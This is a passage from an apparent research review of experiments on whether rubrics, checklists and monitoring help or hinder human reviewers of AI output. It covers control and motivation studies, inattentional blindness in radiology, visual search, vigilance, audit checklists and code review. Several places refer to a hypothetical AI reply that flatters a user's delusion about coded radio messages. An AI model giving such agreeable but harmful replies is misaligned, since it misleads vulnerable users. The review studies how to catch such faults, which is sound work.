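The percentage loss on the hardest pictures is large partly because people seldom got them right anyway. The loss amounts to 0.26 pictures per worker, slightly less than the 0.3 lost on the middle third. Still, most of the loss was on pictures that took some work. Sorting the pictures by how long they took gave a similar result, with a loss of 12.7% on the slowest third and 3.0% on the quickest.

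Other measures of motivation gave similar but weaker results. Correct output fell by 9.6% among the 144 workers who had reopened the coding guidelines during the first set, compared with 4.2% among everyone else. The difference was only marginally significant. If it is real, the cap did more harm to workers who checked the instructions, and these are the people an AI company would most want to apply a rubric.

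The cap also left fewer very poor performers and fewer very good ones. This might suit a buyer of routine labels, who needs steady quality, but it would be bad for red-teaming, where one exceptional tester may find a dangerous behaviour that twenty adequate ones miss.

Herz and Zihlmann ran one trial in 2018 and another in 2020. Before the second trial, they switched to time spent as their main measure of motivation. They registered the prediction about hard pictures only after seeing a hint of it in the first trial, but they had registered the prediction of an overall drop in output for both trials.

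#### How far the result goes

The cap did little to stop shirking, so the 5.5% loss does not predict the effect of ordinary controls. Herz and Zihlmann expect that even moderately effective controls would usually raise performance overall. They also note that they introduced the cap partway through a working relationship, so workers may have taken it as a sign of distrust. People who join an employer that already uses controls may react differently.

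The cap was not a rubric, either. Both groups had the same coding guidelines, and the researchers knew the correct answers for each readable picture. Workers who lost interest made more mistakes of a kind the guidelines already covered. They had no chance to report or overlook a problem that the guidelines didn't mention.

An AI company would nearly repeat the experiment if it limited how many replies a rater could mark as impossible to judge. A rater who had reached the limit would have to score replies she didn't understand. Her record would show fewer skipped replies, and nobody could tell from it which scores were guesses.

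### Work that nobody measures

Other studies have also found that performance improves where employers monitor it and worsens where they don't. *Performance consequences of automated workplace control* (Dorner and Fellner-Röhling, 2025) cites Belot and Schröder (2016) as an example. *Conspicuous Monitoring and Remote Work* (Jensen, Lyons and colleagues, 2020) cites Lu (2012), who found that monitoring some aspects of quality in nursing homes lowered quality in other aspects. Workers shifting effort toward what is monitored would explain these findings, but so would lost motivation, which should lower performance most where nobody checks.

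Jensen and colleagues got the opposite result in their own experiment with 113 herders in northern Kenya. The herders photographed grazing land with a smartphone and recorded whether each photo showed grass, trees or bushes, whether the plants were green or brown, and how many cattle the land could support. Their pay depended on the number of photos they submitted, up to ten a day.

The researchers randomly divided the herders into three groups. One group received no calls. The second group got a phone call from their manager every five days about how much data had arrived. The third got the same call and also learned how much of their data was poor on two measures of quality. Pay and the grounds for dismissal stayed the same for everyone.

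The herders who heard about the quality of their work did better, including on aspects the manager never mentioned. They did no worse on the part of the job that determined their pay. Jensen and colleagues present evidence that the improvement came from greater job satisfaction.

The rules of the job may explain why nothing suffered. Paid photos had to be at least an hour apart, and each took far less than an hour to complete, so herders could work carefully without submitting fewer paid photos. This means γ was close to zero in the two-task model. A rater with a few minutes for each reply doesn't have that spare time. The calls also gave the herders feedback from somebody who had examined their work. Reviewers who get specific comments from a manager, and have time to act on them, may respond as the herders did. A count of completed rubrics would give them much less information to act on.

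### Controls that raised effort

Landry, Lange and colleagues found little sign of hidden costs of control in a natural field experiment with data from nearly 3,000 households (*Is There a Hidden Cost of Control in Naturally Occurring Markets?*). Workers responded to kindness, but they worked hardest when the researchers attached conditions to their rewards. Because the control was a conditional reward rather than surveillance or a restriction, the result is mildly encouraging for a company that wants to pay reviewers a bonus for each unlisted failure they find. It is much weaker evidence about timers or hidden test items.

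Dorner and Fellner-Röhling tested a minimum requirement on a task that involved real work. In each round, 244 agents had 90 seconds to drag up to 50 on-screen sliders to their exact midpoints. Each correct slider earned 12 points for the agent and 12 for the principal the agent worked for. In rounds with control, agents earned nothing unless they placed a minimum number of sliders correctly. This minimum was 4, 13 or 26, depending on the agent, and agents had averaged about 23 in a practice round. The principal decided whether to impose the minimum on some agents, while an algorithm decided at random for the rest.

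In the first round, the researchers' preregistered test, control made no detectable difference. Across all five rounds, agents placed more sliders when a human principal imposed a minimum than when the principal imposed none. Control by the algorithm had no effect. The height of the minimum didn't matter in either case.

The benefit of human control in this experiment is uncertain for two reasons. Human principals chose when to use control, so the rounds with and without it may have differed in other ways. Agents under control also did equally well whether a person or the algorithm had imposed it. The difference came from the uncontrolled rounds, in which agents seemed to do somewhat worse under a human principal than under the algorithm. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that people repay an employer's trust by working harder.

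The method of payment probably explains why agents in the slider task didn't cut back. Kosfeld and Falk's agents kept every point they withheld from the principal, whereas an agent who placed fewer sliders to punish a principal also lost 12 points for each slider left unplaced. Reviewers on a flat fee can reduce their effort without losing anything if nobody notices.

The control did have a negative effect after the task. Each agent received 100 points and could send any part of them to the same principal. The researchers tripled whatever the agent sent, and the principal decided how much to return. Agents who had been under control were less likely to send anything, with no clear difference between control by a person and by the algorithm. The average amount sent did not fall significantly.

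A reviewer who reports a problem outside the rubric also needs some trust that her manager will treat the report as useful rather than distracting. If controls erode that trust, a company could lose such reports while its rubric scores stay high. This is an inference from an experiment in which people played a game about money and nobody had a concern to report.

Dorner and Fellner-Röhling also found no significant effect of control in one round on the agent's work in the next. Bénabou and Tirole's model predicts that discouragement will outlast the control. But agents paid by the piece for a dull task have little intrinsic motivation to lose, and these agents had only minutes to form an opinion of the task.

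### Monitoring in ordinary workplaces

Nagin and colleagues (2002) studied the reverse case, in which a call-centre employer monitored its employees less. In Ploner and colleagues' summary, a significant fraction of employees took advantage, while Herz and Zihlmann write that performance fell among most of them. According to Jensen and colleagues, employees who felt positively about their employer did not shirk more when monitoring fell. Nagin and colleagues examined only one aspect of performance, so their study shows that monitoring can sustain effort but not whether it harms other parts of the job.

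New monitoring technology can also improve the behaviour it targets when pay stays the same. Jensen and colleagues cite work by Staats and colleagues on hand hygiene among health workers, and by Pierce and colleagues (2015) on restaurant staff. But they also cite De Rochambeau (2017), who found that closer monitoring of Liberian truck drivers lowered the performance of those who had previously done well. Similarly, the cap on skipped pictures did the most harm to the workers who had been trying hardest.

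Failing to wash hands resembles a failure listed in a rubric, because everyone knows the requirement and an observer can see whether a worker has met it. A company could reasonably expect a similar gain from monitoring whether reviewers complete each rubric item, but the gain would not show that they had become more alert to anything else.

Meta-analyses are less favourable to monitoring. Dorner and Fellner-Röhling report that three recent ones, by Ravid and colleagues (2023), Siegel and colleagues (2022) and König (2025), found no consistent improvement in performance from automated monitoring, but found more stress. Few of the underlying studies followed workers over time, and few used validated measures.

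If the effect of monitoring depends on the job, we would expect the average to be inconsistent. Other reviews that Dorner and Fellner-Röhling cite found that monitored workers tended to perform better when they had feedback and consequences, and worse when the task was difficult or the monitoring was intense. The herders had feedback and an easy task, but red-teaming is difficult, so a company that monitors red-teamers closely has less reason to expect their performance to improve.

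### From paid tasks to AI review

Unlike most of these controls, a rubric also teaches people what to look for. The workers in these experiments generally had the same instructions with or without the control. An annotator who learns from a rubric how to recognise an unsupported medical claim might gain far more accuracy than the 5.5% that the picture coders lost. The experiments are therefore better evidence about the controls that often accompany a rubric, such as quotas, time tracking and threats to reject work, than about the rubric itself.

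Which experiment applies best depends partly on how the reviewer is paid. An annotator who gets a flat fee for a batch of ratings, with little risk of rejection, is in much the same position as the picture coders. An annotator paid per item has a reason to keep up her speed. But the slider task paid only for correct work, and a buyer usually can't verify every rating, so piece rates may maintain the quantity of her work but not its quality.

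Release reviewers work in a different setting from any of these studies. They have salaries, reputations and colleagues, and some care a great deal about whether a model is safe. They may have more motivation to lose than anonymous students do, but also stronger reasons to keep working carefully under a procedure they dislike. An experiment with one-off partners can't show which matters more.

The tasks were also short. The picture coders needed about seven minutes for each set, so the experiment could not show whether their reaction to the cap would have faded with familiarity or become a habit. It also could not show how monitoring affects alertness over a long shift, which psychologists have studied separately.

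Hard pictures are the closest match in these experiments to failures that a rubric doesn't list, because workers got them right only by continuing to look when they could have stopped. If reviewers save effort in the same way, they will skim long and confusing replies and miss more of their faults. The reply to the man with the radio is different, because a conscientious rater could read every word of it without seeing anything wrong.

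## Experiments on noticing what one was not told to look for

People who concentrate on one task often fail to notice something else in plain view, which psychologists call inattentional blindness. In the best-known demonstration, Simons and Chabris (1999) asked people to watch a video of a ball game and count one team's passes. About half of the viewers missed a person in a gorilla suit who walked through the game. They were doing what the researchers had asked, so a lack of motivation is an unlikely explanation. A rater who checks every fact in the reply about the radio but doesn't notice the flattery may be making the same kind of mistake.

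People tend to notice unexpected things more often when those things resemble what they are looking for. *Inattentional blindness in medicine* (Hults, Ding and colleagues, 2024) describes experiments in which participants track black shapes on a screen and ignore white ones. They notice an unexpected dark grey shape more often than a light grey one, and the pattern reverses when they track the white shapes. If this carries over to text, a rater checking for false statements would notice a misleading statistic more readily than a harmful compliment, even if the rubric mentioned neither.

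### Large findings that radiologists missed

*Error and discrepancy in radiology* describes an experiment in which Drew and colleagues (2013) asked 24 experienced radiologists to each search five CT scans for lung nodules, small growths that can be a sign of cancer. The researchers had inserted a picture of a gorilla, 48 times the size of the average nodule, into the last scan. Twenty of the 24 radiologists didn't report it, and eye tracking showed that 12 of those 20 had looked directly at it. When the researchers showed them the image again, all of them saw the gorilla, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *The (Really Scary) Invisible Gorilla*.

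*Eye Movements in Medical Image Perception* (Wu and Wolfe, 2019) describes a scheme that sorts misses into three types by where and for how long people looked. In a search error, the eyes never land on the target. In a recognition error, they land on it only briefly. In a decision error, the person looks at it for a long time or repeatedly but still doesn't report it. In one study of chest X-rays, about 30% of misses were search errors, 25% were recognition errors and 45% were decision errors. A company that logs whether its raters scrolled to the end of each reply can therefore rule out only some of the ways they might miss a fault.

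*The invisible breast cancer* (Williams, Carrigan and colleagues, 2021) tested radiologists with findings they do need to report, instead of a gorilla, which none would expect to see in a lung. The researchers asked 50 radiologists to mark every lung nodule of at least 3 mm in a series of scans, and gave no instructions about other abnormalities. The last scan also showed swollen lymph nodes and a breast mass 9.1 cm across, about 30 times as wide as the smallest nodules. Afterwards, the radiologists answered yes/no questions, ending with whether the scan had shown signs of each condition. Sixty-six percent of them missed the breast mass, and 30% missed the lymph nodes.

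The true miss rate for the mass may be slightly higher. Two of the 17 radiologists who reported the mass had said they noticed no other medically relevant findings, so the direct question may have prompted them.

Experience made no detectable difference. Radiologists who noticed the mass had practised for about as long as those who missed it. The two groups had also found about the same share of the nodules (60% against 58%), so a manager couldn't have used nodule scores to tell who had missed the cancer. Location may have mattered more, since the mass lay outside the chest wall, where nobody would look for lung nodules, while the lymph nodes lay inside it.

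#### When the instructions named the findings

In a second study, Williams and colleagues showed the same scan and a normal one to 30 other radiologists online. This time, participants marked what they saw using a checklist of abnormalities that included lung nodules, a breast mass, swollen lymph nodes, pneumonia and a blocked lung artery. Only one of the 30 missed the breast mass, and three missed the lymph nodes. Nobody reported either finding on the normal scan, so the list had not simply made people more likely to tick those boxes.

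The list probably explains much of the second group's better performance, but that group also had an easier task because they viewed two scans instead of seven and didn't have to mark each nodule. To separate the two effects, researchers would need a group that marked nodules and also had the list.

#### Whether this is inattentional blindness

Hults and colleagues argue that many medical studies of inattentional blindness, including these, don't clearly measure it. By their definition, the object must be entirely unexpected, the main task must not require people to find it, and the researchers must measure noticing directly. The scan in Williams and colleagues' first study contained two unexpected findings. A radiologist who noticed one might have started looking for others, or stopped looking altogether, so only the first finding each person noticed is a clean test. Hults and colleagues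 also exclude the second study, because people with a list know what might appear.

The distinction affects the choice of remedy, although, as Hults and colleagues acknowledge, it makes no difference to a patient whose cancer goes undetected. Some tests of attention and personality predict who will miss things they know might appear, but a meta-analysis of 74 samples found little sign that cognitive ability predicts who will notice something wholly unexpected. If that finding is right, an AI company couldn't solve the problem by hiring reviewers with better attention. Hults and colleagues suggest a further review by people with different expectations or goals.

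The criticism also points to a difference between two kinds of AI review. A rater whose rubric covers only accuracy and tone has no reason to expect other problems, so her failure to notice one could fairly be called inattentional blindness. If the rubric also includes "flag any other problem", she has to divide her attention between precise items and a vague one.

### Aids that improve the main task

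All of these radiologists had a particular target in mind when they read the scans, so the studies can't show that a narrow task made them miss more than open search would have. Some experiments on surgery come closer to that comparison. Hults and colleagues describe one in which surgeons and trainees steered a camera through a model of a patient, with or without a computer overlay that outlined the anatomy. The overlay made their steering more accurate, but only 1 of the 15 people who used it noticed either a stray screw or a misplaced optic nerve, compared with 12 of the 17 who used an ordinary display.

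In a similar experiment, 9 of 10 people without image guidance noticed a surgical clip, compared with 14 of 40 who had some form of guidance. In a third experiment, participants watched a video of an operation without having to handle any equipment, and an overlay made no substantial difference to what they noticed. A demanding task did make a difference. 47% of those who simply watched saw a stray swab, compared with 8% of those who also had to count the instruments' movements. The researchers think overlays did harm in the earlier experiments because using them took effort. If rubrics work the same way, a laborious one would narrow reviewers' attention more than a short, simple one.

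Having a focus doesn't always narrow what people find. In another experiment that Hults and colleagues review, radiologists learned that a patient was going to donate either a kidney or part of the liver. They searched that organ more thoroughly, but the number of abnormalities they found did not differ significantly between the two organs. The researchers had asked them to report anything of concern, which may have kept their search broad.

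### Exact targets and broad categories

Many rubrics combine precise items with a catch-all. In *How did I miss that?*, Wolfe, Alaoui Soce and Schill (2017) built a laboratory task with a similar mixture, called mixed hybrid search. They designed it to model incidental findings, the abnormalities that radiologists should report even though they are looking for something else.

Each participant first memorised six targets. Three were specific pictures, such as one particular rabbit, and three were categories, such as masks, furniture or plants. Once they had achieved the required perfect score on a memory test, participants searched hundreds of displays of several objects each. In the version closest to radiology, each display contained zero, one or two targets, and participants clicked on every target they found. Only a fifth of the targets that appeared came from the categories.

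When a display contained a single target, the 12 participants missed 3.6% of the targets that were among the specific pictures and 36.6% of those that belonged to a category. *The Manifestation of Incidental Findings in Different Experimental Visual Search Paradigms* (Rubtsova and Gorbunova, 2022) also found lower accuracy for categories when 14 people searched for groceries online.

Wolfe and colleagues' explanation is that people learn from experience roughly how long it takes to find a target, and they give up after about that long. If they learn this from easy targets, they give up too soon to find the harder ones. Similarly, a rater who can settle the precise items quickly might move on before she has really considered the catch-all.

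One comparison suggests that searching for exact targets can make people miss vaguer ones. In an earlier version of the task, participants missed significantly more category targets when they had to find three specific pictures as well as three categories than when they had only the categories. But the pictures also doubled the number of things they had to remember. When Wolfe and colleagues compared the mixed search with a search for six categories, participants still missed more in the mixed search, but the difference fell just short of their strict threshold for statistical significance.

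#### Attempts to reduce the misses

Nartker, Alaoui-Soce and Wolfe (2020), in *Visual search errors are persistent in a laboratory analog of the incidental*, tried three remedies. The first was reminding people of the categories. In one block of the experiment, about every tenth trial showed a red box around a single object, usually one from a target category, and participants said whether it was a target. They missed only 2% of the marked targets, but the reminders didn't help them in the ordinary displays. Reminders also didn't help when there was only one picture and one category to remember. People still failed to find targets even though they remembered the categories and could easily recognise their members.

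The second remedy was to ask two questions about each display, first whether it contained any of the specific pictures and then whether it contained anything from the categories. This didn't help either. Participants spent a little over two seconds on the first question and about one second on the other. If they hadn't come across a category target while looking for the pictures, they made only a cursory search for one. An "any other concerns" box at the end of a rubric may fail in the same way.

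The third was a full checklist of all six targets, shown beside the display. Participants had to click "yes" or "no" for each target before moving on.

| Remedy | Category targets missed | Time per display |
|---|---|---|
| Reminders, with three pictures and three categories | 30% | Little change |
| Reminders, with one picture and one category | 26% | Little change |
| Separate answers for pictures and categories | 35% | About 3 seconds |
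| A "yes" or "no" for every target | About 18% | About 8.5 seconds |

Each experiment used a different group of 11 or 12 people. The checklist experiment also included more displays with targets, which could by itself have made people more alert. But the experiment in which Wolfe and colleagues' participants missed 36.6% used the same mixture of displays, so the checklist seems to have halved the misses.

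This is good evidence for putting a fault on a checklist even when people can name only its general category. The writers of the radio rubric didn't need to imagine a man who hears coded messages. They could have made raters answer a broader question every time, such as whether the reply encourages a false belief. The experiment doesn't show whether people would notice a fault outside every category, because every target was on the list.

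The time a checklist would add in practice is harder to judge. Mouse clicks took up part of the extra five seconds, and Nartker and colleagues note that a few seconds would matter little to a radiologist who spends minutes on a scan. If the checklist doubled or tripled the time for each case, it would probably be unacceptable. They expect the real increase to fall somewhere in between. They also think clinicians would rebel against a form that listed every possible incidental finding, and AI raters might well feel the same about a rubric that listed every possible harm.

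Some clinicians told the researchers that they look at an image with no particular question in mind before reading why the patient had the scan. Nartker and colleagues propose testing this by asking about the categories before revealing the specific targets. The equivalent for AI review would be to ask raters for their general concerns before they open the rubric.

### Rare faults

People are more likely to miss a kind of target when it is rare, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. Wolfe and colleagues measured it by varying how often each kind of target appeared while keeping a target in half of all displays.

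| Share of displays containing that kind of target | Specific pictures missed | Category targets missed |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 5% | 14% |
| 25% | 9% | 23% |
| 10% | 17% | 37.5% |

Making the specific pictures rarer more than tripled participants' miss rate for them, even though participants knew exactly what the pictures looked like. Serious failures in a well-tested AI model may be much rarer than one reply in ten, so reviewers could miss many of them even with a rubric that describes them precisely. Planting extra faults for reviewers to find is one possible remedy.

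Rarity also complicates any comparison of listed and unlisted failures in real work. Rubric writers tend to know about common failures, so the ones they leave out are probably rarer on average. Reviewers would then miss a larger share of the unlisted failures even if the rubric had no effect on their attention.

### Long periods of watching

Detection also declines as people keep watching, which psychologists call the vigilance decrement. In *The role of choice in vigilance performance*, Dember, Galinsky and Warm (1992) had 80 students watch a bar of light flash on a screen every 1.5 seconds for 50 minutes. One flash in 40 was slightly shorter than the rest, and the students had to press a key when they saw it. They caught significantly fewer of the short flashes as the session went on.

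False alarms also fell, from 3.2% of ordinary flashes in the first ten minutes to about 1.5% in the last ten. The students had therefore become less willing to respond, which may account for some of the missed flashes.

#### Whether monitoring helps

People watching for rare signals seem to do better when someone is assessing them, although economic models suggest that monitoring can lower motivation. In *Examining Social Facilitation In Vigilance*, Claypoole and Szalma (2017) found that people responded faster and gave fewer false alarms when a supervisor was present. In *Facilitating Sustained Attention* (2018), the same researchers gave 132 people a 24-minute task. People gave fewer false alarms when an observer was evaluating them, but the mere presence of another person didn't significantly improve performance. Dember and colleagues cite Putz (1975), who found that people performed better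 when they knew they were being watched, even through closed-circuit television or a one-way window.

Fewer false alarms are an improvement if people still catch as many signals. If a supervisor's presence reduced a reviewer's false-alarm rate from 20% to 10% while her hit rate stayed at 60%, her d′ would rise from about 1.1 to 1.5. Her colleagues would waste less time on replies that have no faults, but she would catch no more faults than before.

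These tasks also have only one kind of signal, which the researchers describe to everyone in advance. The tasks contain no unlisted failures, so the results can't show whether monitoring draws attention away from them. The results are some evidence against the idea that monitoring generally makes people careless about what they are supposed to detect.

#### Whether choice helps

Dember and colleagues mainly wanted to test the effect of choice. They let half of the students choose an easy or a difficult version of the task, then ignored the choice and assigned the version at random. Detection declined much less over the session in this group than among students who had no choice, although the groups' overall detection rates didn't differ significantly. False alarms were similar in both groups, so the researchers concluded that choice had helped people perceive the signals and had not just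 made them more willing to press the key. They attributed the benefit to intrinsic motivation.

A later test was less encouraging. In *The Effect Of Perceived Choice On Performance, Workload, And Stress*, people watched for targets while moving through a scene from a first-person view. The results only partly supported the predicted benefits of choice, with a marginal reduction in false alarms. An AI company could easily let red-teamers choose which kind of harm to probe, or raters choose their topics, but it would be unwise to count on this to keep them alert.

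### From pictures to AI output

People can overlook things they read, even though a conscientious reader takes in a reply sentence by sentence and is unlikely to skip a whole section, as someone searching a picture might. Kates, Perche and colleagues (2021), in *Don't blink*, gave 90 physicians four written radiology reports and three minutes for each. One report contained a sentence that didn't belong there. About half of the physicians got a line from the television series *Doctor Who*, and 75% of them pointed it out. The others got a medical-sounding sentence about the patient's pupils that had nothing to do with the scan, and only 22% of them pointed it out.

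Some physicians may have noticed the sentence about the pupils and not thought it worth mentioning, since it described a normal eye examination. Even so, the gap should concern people who review AI output, because language models usually make their mistakes in fluent prose that suits the subject. The physicians had no detailed rubric, only a form on which to describe any abnormalities, grade how serious they were and suggest what to do next. People can therefore miss this kind of thing without a rubric, and open search may leave many faults undetected.

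AI failures can also be harder to recognise than the laboratory targets. Anyone who looks at a chair knows that it is furniture, so people who missed chairs in mixed hybrid search hadn't attended to them properly. But a rater might think carefully about the sentence that praises the man's gift and still conclude that it is kind. That would be a decision error, and a second look might not correct it. She would need to know why agreeing with a delusion can be dangerous, which a good rubric could explain.

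## Trials of checklists in auditing, code review and clinical assessment

Several professions have tested whether written lists help experts notice faults. Auditors examine a company's accounts and give an opinion on whether they present its finances fairly. Auditing is a particularly hard case because people who commit fraud try to hide it, and a manager who knows what auditors usually check can arrange the books to pass.

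Fraud checklists therefore tend to list "red flags", circumstances that make fraud more likely, such as executive pay that depends on ambitious sales targets. The auditor ticks the red flags that are present and then rates the overall risk of fraud. Similarly, a release reviewer goes through a set of test results before judging whether a model is safe.

### Fraud checklists

Wood's *The impact of decision aid use on the dilution effect* summarises an experiment in which Pincus (1989) asked auditors to assess a company, with or without a red-flag questionnaire. When the company had committed fraud, auditors with the questionnaire rated the risk of fraud lower than those without it. When there was no fraud, the questionnaire made no significant difference.

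The results suggest that the questionnaire made auditors worse at telling the two companies apart. If it had only made them less suspicious, we would expect lower ratings in both cases, although ratings of the honest company may have had less room to fall. Pincus offered two possible reasons why auditors with the questionnaire were worse at distinguishing the companies. They may have considered fewer of the relevant facts, or they may have given equal attention to good and bad signs while auditors without it concentrated on the bad ones.

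Asare and Wright (2004), in *The Effectiveness of Alternative Risk Assessment and Program Planning Tools*, gave 69 auditors a real fraud case that had led to enforcement action by the US Securities and Exchange Commission. Here too, auditors who used a standard risk checklist rated the risk lower than those who had no checklist. All the auditors assessed the same fraudulent company, so the experiment can't show whether the checklist would also have lowered ratings of an honest company.

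The auditors also had to plan what to investigate. Some received a standard audit programme, a ready-made set of procedures, and others did not. Those with the programme designed less effective plans, judged against a benchmark validated by a panel of experts. They were also no more willing to consult fraud specialists, who might have made up for the weaker plans.

Auditors who rated the risk higher did not plan better procedures, but they were more inclined to consult a specialist. A checklist that lowers risk ratings could therefore make auditors less likely to ask for help. If AI companies' reviewers behave the same way, a rubric that makes a model look safer than it is might also make them less likely to consult an expert.

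Partly filled-in forms may cause a related problem. *Mitigating Workpaper Default Effects That Impair Auditors' Risk Assessment Accuracy* cites a 2018 study by Bonner, Majors and Ritter in which auditors assessed risks that had changed since the previous year. The auditors were more likely to keep the old ratings when these were already in the spaces for the new ones. Something similar could happen at an AI company that starts each release review from the last model's completed form.

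#### When irrelevant facts count as reassurance

Wood suspected that red-flag lists encourage auditors to compare a company with a mental picture of a typical fraud. Auditors would then treat a fact that doesn't match the picture as evidence of honesty, even if it has nothing to do with fraud. Psychologists call this the dilution effect, in which irrelevant facts reduce the weight people give to relevant evidence.

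To test the idea, Wood gave 140 auditors, who averaged just over three years' experience, a description of a college textbook publisher. Some auditors first received a list of 19 red flags to mark as present or absent. Some descriptions included irrelevant facts, such as the company's decision to drop one of its 11 holidays. The auditors then rated the likelihood of fraud from 0 to 9, with higher numbers meaning a greater risk than normal.

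| Auditors | Facts in the description | Rating of lower-risk company | Rating of higher-risk company | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With the list | Relevant only | 5.58 | 7.00 | 1.42 |
| With the list | Relevant and irrelevant | 4.82 | 6.50 | 1.68 |
| Without the list | Relevant only | 5.61 | 6.07 | 0.46 |
| Without the list | Relevant and irrelevant | 5.37 | 6.60 | 1.23 |

On average, irrelevant facts lowered the ratings of auditors with the list by 0.63 points and raised the other auditors' ratings by 0.15. Wood concludes that the list impaired judgment. The evidence is fairly weak, because the difference was significant only in a one-sided test, which counts only a difference in the predicted direction.

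The last column of the table is more favourable to the list. Auditors who used the list separated the two companies more widely, whether or not the description contained irrelevant facts. Wood didn't test this difference, so it may be due to chance. But a real effect would make sense, because the higher-risk company had bonuses tied to aggressive sales goals and several members of the chief executive's family on its board, and the list had an item for each of these signs.

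Unlike the questionnaire in Pincus's fraud case, the list also didn't lower overall ratings of the higher-risk company. So the experiments don't support a general claim that red-flag lists make auditors miss fraud. A list may help when it includes the important signs, but none of these experiments separately measured how well auditors noticed signs missing from the list.

### A checklist about something else

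Auditors use a disclosure checklist to confirm that a company's accounts contain all the information the rules require. The checklist doesn't cover whether the company's accounting methods are reasonable, but an auditor who finds nothing missing might still feel reassured about the methods.

Van Rinsum, Maas and Stolker (2013), in *Disclosure Checklists and Bias in Audit Judgments*, tested this with 55 auditors at two Dutch offices of one of the four largest accounting firms. The auditors read two cases about an invented company. In one, the company valued a patent in a way that lowered the current year's profit, which can make later years look better. In the other, it raised its profit by counting revenue from an unfinished construction project. Both methods were aggressive, but neither clearly broke the rules.

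About half of the auditors filled in a disclosure checklist before they rated each method on an 11-point scale from fully unacceptable to fully acceptable. The checklists had 14 items for the patent and 11 for the construction project. The researchers had made sure that the accounts included every applicable disclosure.

| Case | Average acceptability without the checklist | Average acceptability with the checklist |
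|---|---|---|
| Patent | 4.21 | 6.22 |
| Construction project | 4.21 | 5.78 |

The checklist had a larger effect on auditors who had been told that the company's management hired them than on those who thought they worked for an independent audit committee. Who hired them made no difference by itself. Van Rinsum and colleagues think that a completed checklist lets auditors justify the conclusion their client would prefer. In the journal version, *Disclosure Checklists and Auditors' Judgments of Aggressive Accounting* (2017), they suggest that the checklist induces "a less critical state of mind".

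A release reviewer could be in much the same position. She might confirm that a model's developers have run and documented every required evaluation, and then have to decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable. Checking the documentation would be little help with that decision. If the Dutch result carries over, completing the checklist would make her more lenient, especially if she answers to executives who want to launch the model.

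The auditors' answers make the result harder to explain as simple reassurance. On average, the auditors marked two or three items on each list as missing, even though the accounts contained them. Those who marked more items as missing did not rate the methods as less acceptable. Filling in the list may therefore have mattered more than the answers, although the group was too small to rule out a modest relationship between answers and ratings.

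The auditors don't seem to have noticed the effect. Those with and without the checklist felt about equally able to judge objectively and about equally comfortable with their judgments. An AI company could not count on finding this kind of bias by asking its reviewers whether a checklist had influenced them.

Auditors in the experiment were more lenient with the checklist, but they didn't necessarily make more mistakes, because Van Rinsum and colleagues designed the cases to be ambiguous and told the auditors that there was no single correct answer. They didn't include a company with ordinary accounting methods, so the checklist may have made auditors more accepting of everything. This is still the closest result from auditing to a rubric changing how people judge something it doesn't mention. The rater who scores the radio reply for accuracy and tone may likewise be more willing to call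 it acceptable overall.

### Whether better lists would solve the problem

Boritz and Timoshenko (2014), in *On the Use of Checklists in Auditing*, argue that researchers have blamed checklists in general for the faults of one kind of checklist. Many of the experiments used generic lists and left each auditor to combine the answers into an overall rating. Boritz and Timoshenko recommend adapting fraud checklists to the client and the task, and using a formal model to combine the answers.

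Some evidence supports the second recommendation. Eining, Jones and Loebbecke (1997), in *Reliance on Decision Aids*, compared auditors who had a checklist, a statistical model that suggested a risk rating, an interactive expert system, or no aid. Auditors with the statistical model distinguished levels of fraud risk better than those with a checklist or no aid. Auditors with the expert system did better still and were more consistent in what they decided to do next. Van Rinsum and colleagues report that the checklist was no better than no aid.

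A formula ignores any fact it doesn't list, so an irrelevant fact can't lower a fraud-risk rating, but an unlisted sign of fraud that an auditor notices can't raise it either. HealthBench has the same limitation because it scores medical conversations by adding up points for separate criteria. The radio reply would keep its full marks for accuracy and tone however a company weighted the two. A company that combines scores by formula would need to let reviewers override the total or report a concern separately.

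Working in groups may also help. *The impact of groups and decision aid reliance on fraud risk assessment* (Alon and Dwyer, 2010) found that groups with a list of fraud risk factors made better decisions, even though they relied on the list less. This suggests that a list can be a useful starting point for discussion. But a release team that discusses its concerns resembles these groups more than an annotator who works alone does.

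#### Dividing one judgment into several

A rubric also changes a judgment by splitting it into parts, and experiments on auditors suggest that the effect depends on how it is split. Simon, Smith and Zimbelman (2018), in *The Influence of Judgment Decomposition on Auditors' Fraud Risk Assessments*, examined the common advice to rate the likelihood of a risk separately from its size. Auditors who did so were less concerned about high-risk fraud schemes than auditors who gave a single overall rating. The same pattern appeared in tasks unrelated to auditing.

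Favere-Marchesi (2013) found a more encouraging result with 60 audit managers, according to its abstract. Some only sorted the signs of fraud into categories, while others also judged each part of the fraud risk separately. When the client's management seemed to have a good attitude, the auditors who made separate judgments responded more to changes in the incentives and opportunities for fraud. They also saw more need to revise the audit plan and do extra testing.

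Separate ratings can stop one reassuring feature from hiding a problem elsewhere. A rater who has to score a reply's effect on the user's beliefs separately from its tone is less likely to let a kind tone influence both scores. But splitting a single danger into likelihood and severity might make it seem less alarming, so a company shouldn't assume that more criteria will make its reviewers more careful.

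### A checklist in code review

Code review is closer to the work of people who check AI agents. A developer reads someone else's changes to a program and comments on any problems before the changes go into use. *Less is More* (Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues, 2022) tested whether a checklist would help developers find security flaws. Unlike most studies of checklists, it included a group that was told what kind of problem to look for but had no list.

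The 150 participants, most of them software engineers, reviewed 160 lines of code for registering users on a website. The researchers had planted two flaws. The code could write users' private information to an error log, and it protected passwords with MD5, an outdated algorithm that attackers can break.

Braz and colleagues randomly assigned participants to four groups with different instructions. The first group received no special instructions. The second was told that the researchers were interested in security issues and read a definition of a vulnerability. The other two received the same information and a checklist. One checklist had 22 items, some irrelevant to the code, and the other had seven items chosen to fit it. Participants with a checklist had to work through it, and the software warned them if they left any item unanswered.

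| Instructions | Reviewers | Found the logging flaw | Found the outdated algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33 | 1 (3%) | 7 (21%) |
| Look for security issues | 41 | 19 (46%) | 25 (61%) |
| Security instructions and 22-item list | 35 | 16 (46%) | 20 (57%) |
| Security instructions and 7-item tailored list | 41 | 19 (46%) | 28 (68%) |

The security instructions greatly increased the share of flaws that reviewers found. Counting both flaws together, reviewers without instructions found 8 and missed 58 (12% found), while those with only the security instructions found 44 and missed 38 (54% found), a little more than a fourfold increase. Braz and colleagues describe reviewers who received the instructions, with or without a list, as eight times more likely to find a flaw, but that figure compares odds, the number of flaws found divided by the number missed.

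Neither checklist significantly improved on the security instructions alone. The tailored list was short, covered both flaws and contained only items that applied to the code. Reviewers who had it found more of the outdated algorithms than those with only the security instructions, but the difference could be due to chance. This counts against the view that checklists fail because they are generic.

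#### Why the lists may not have helped

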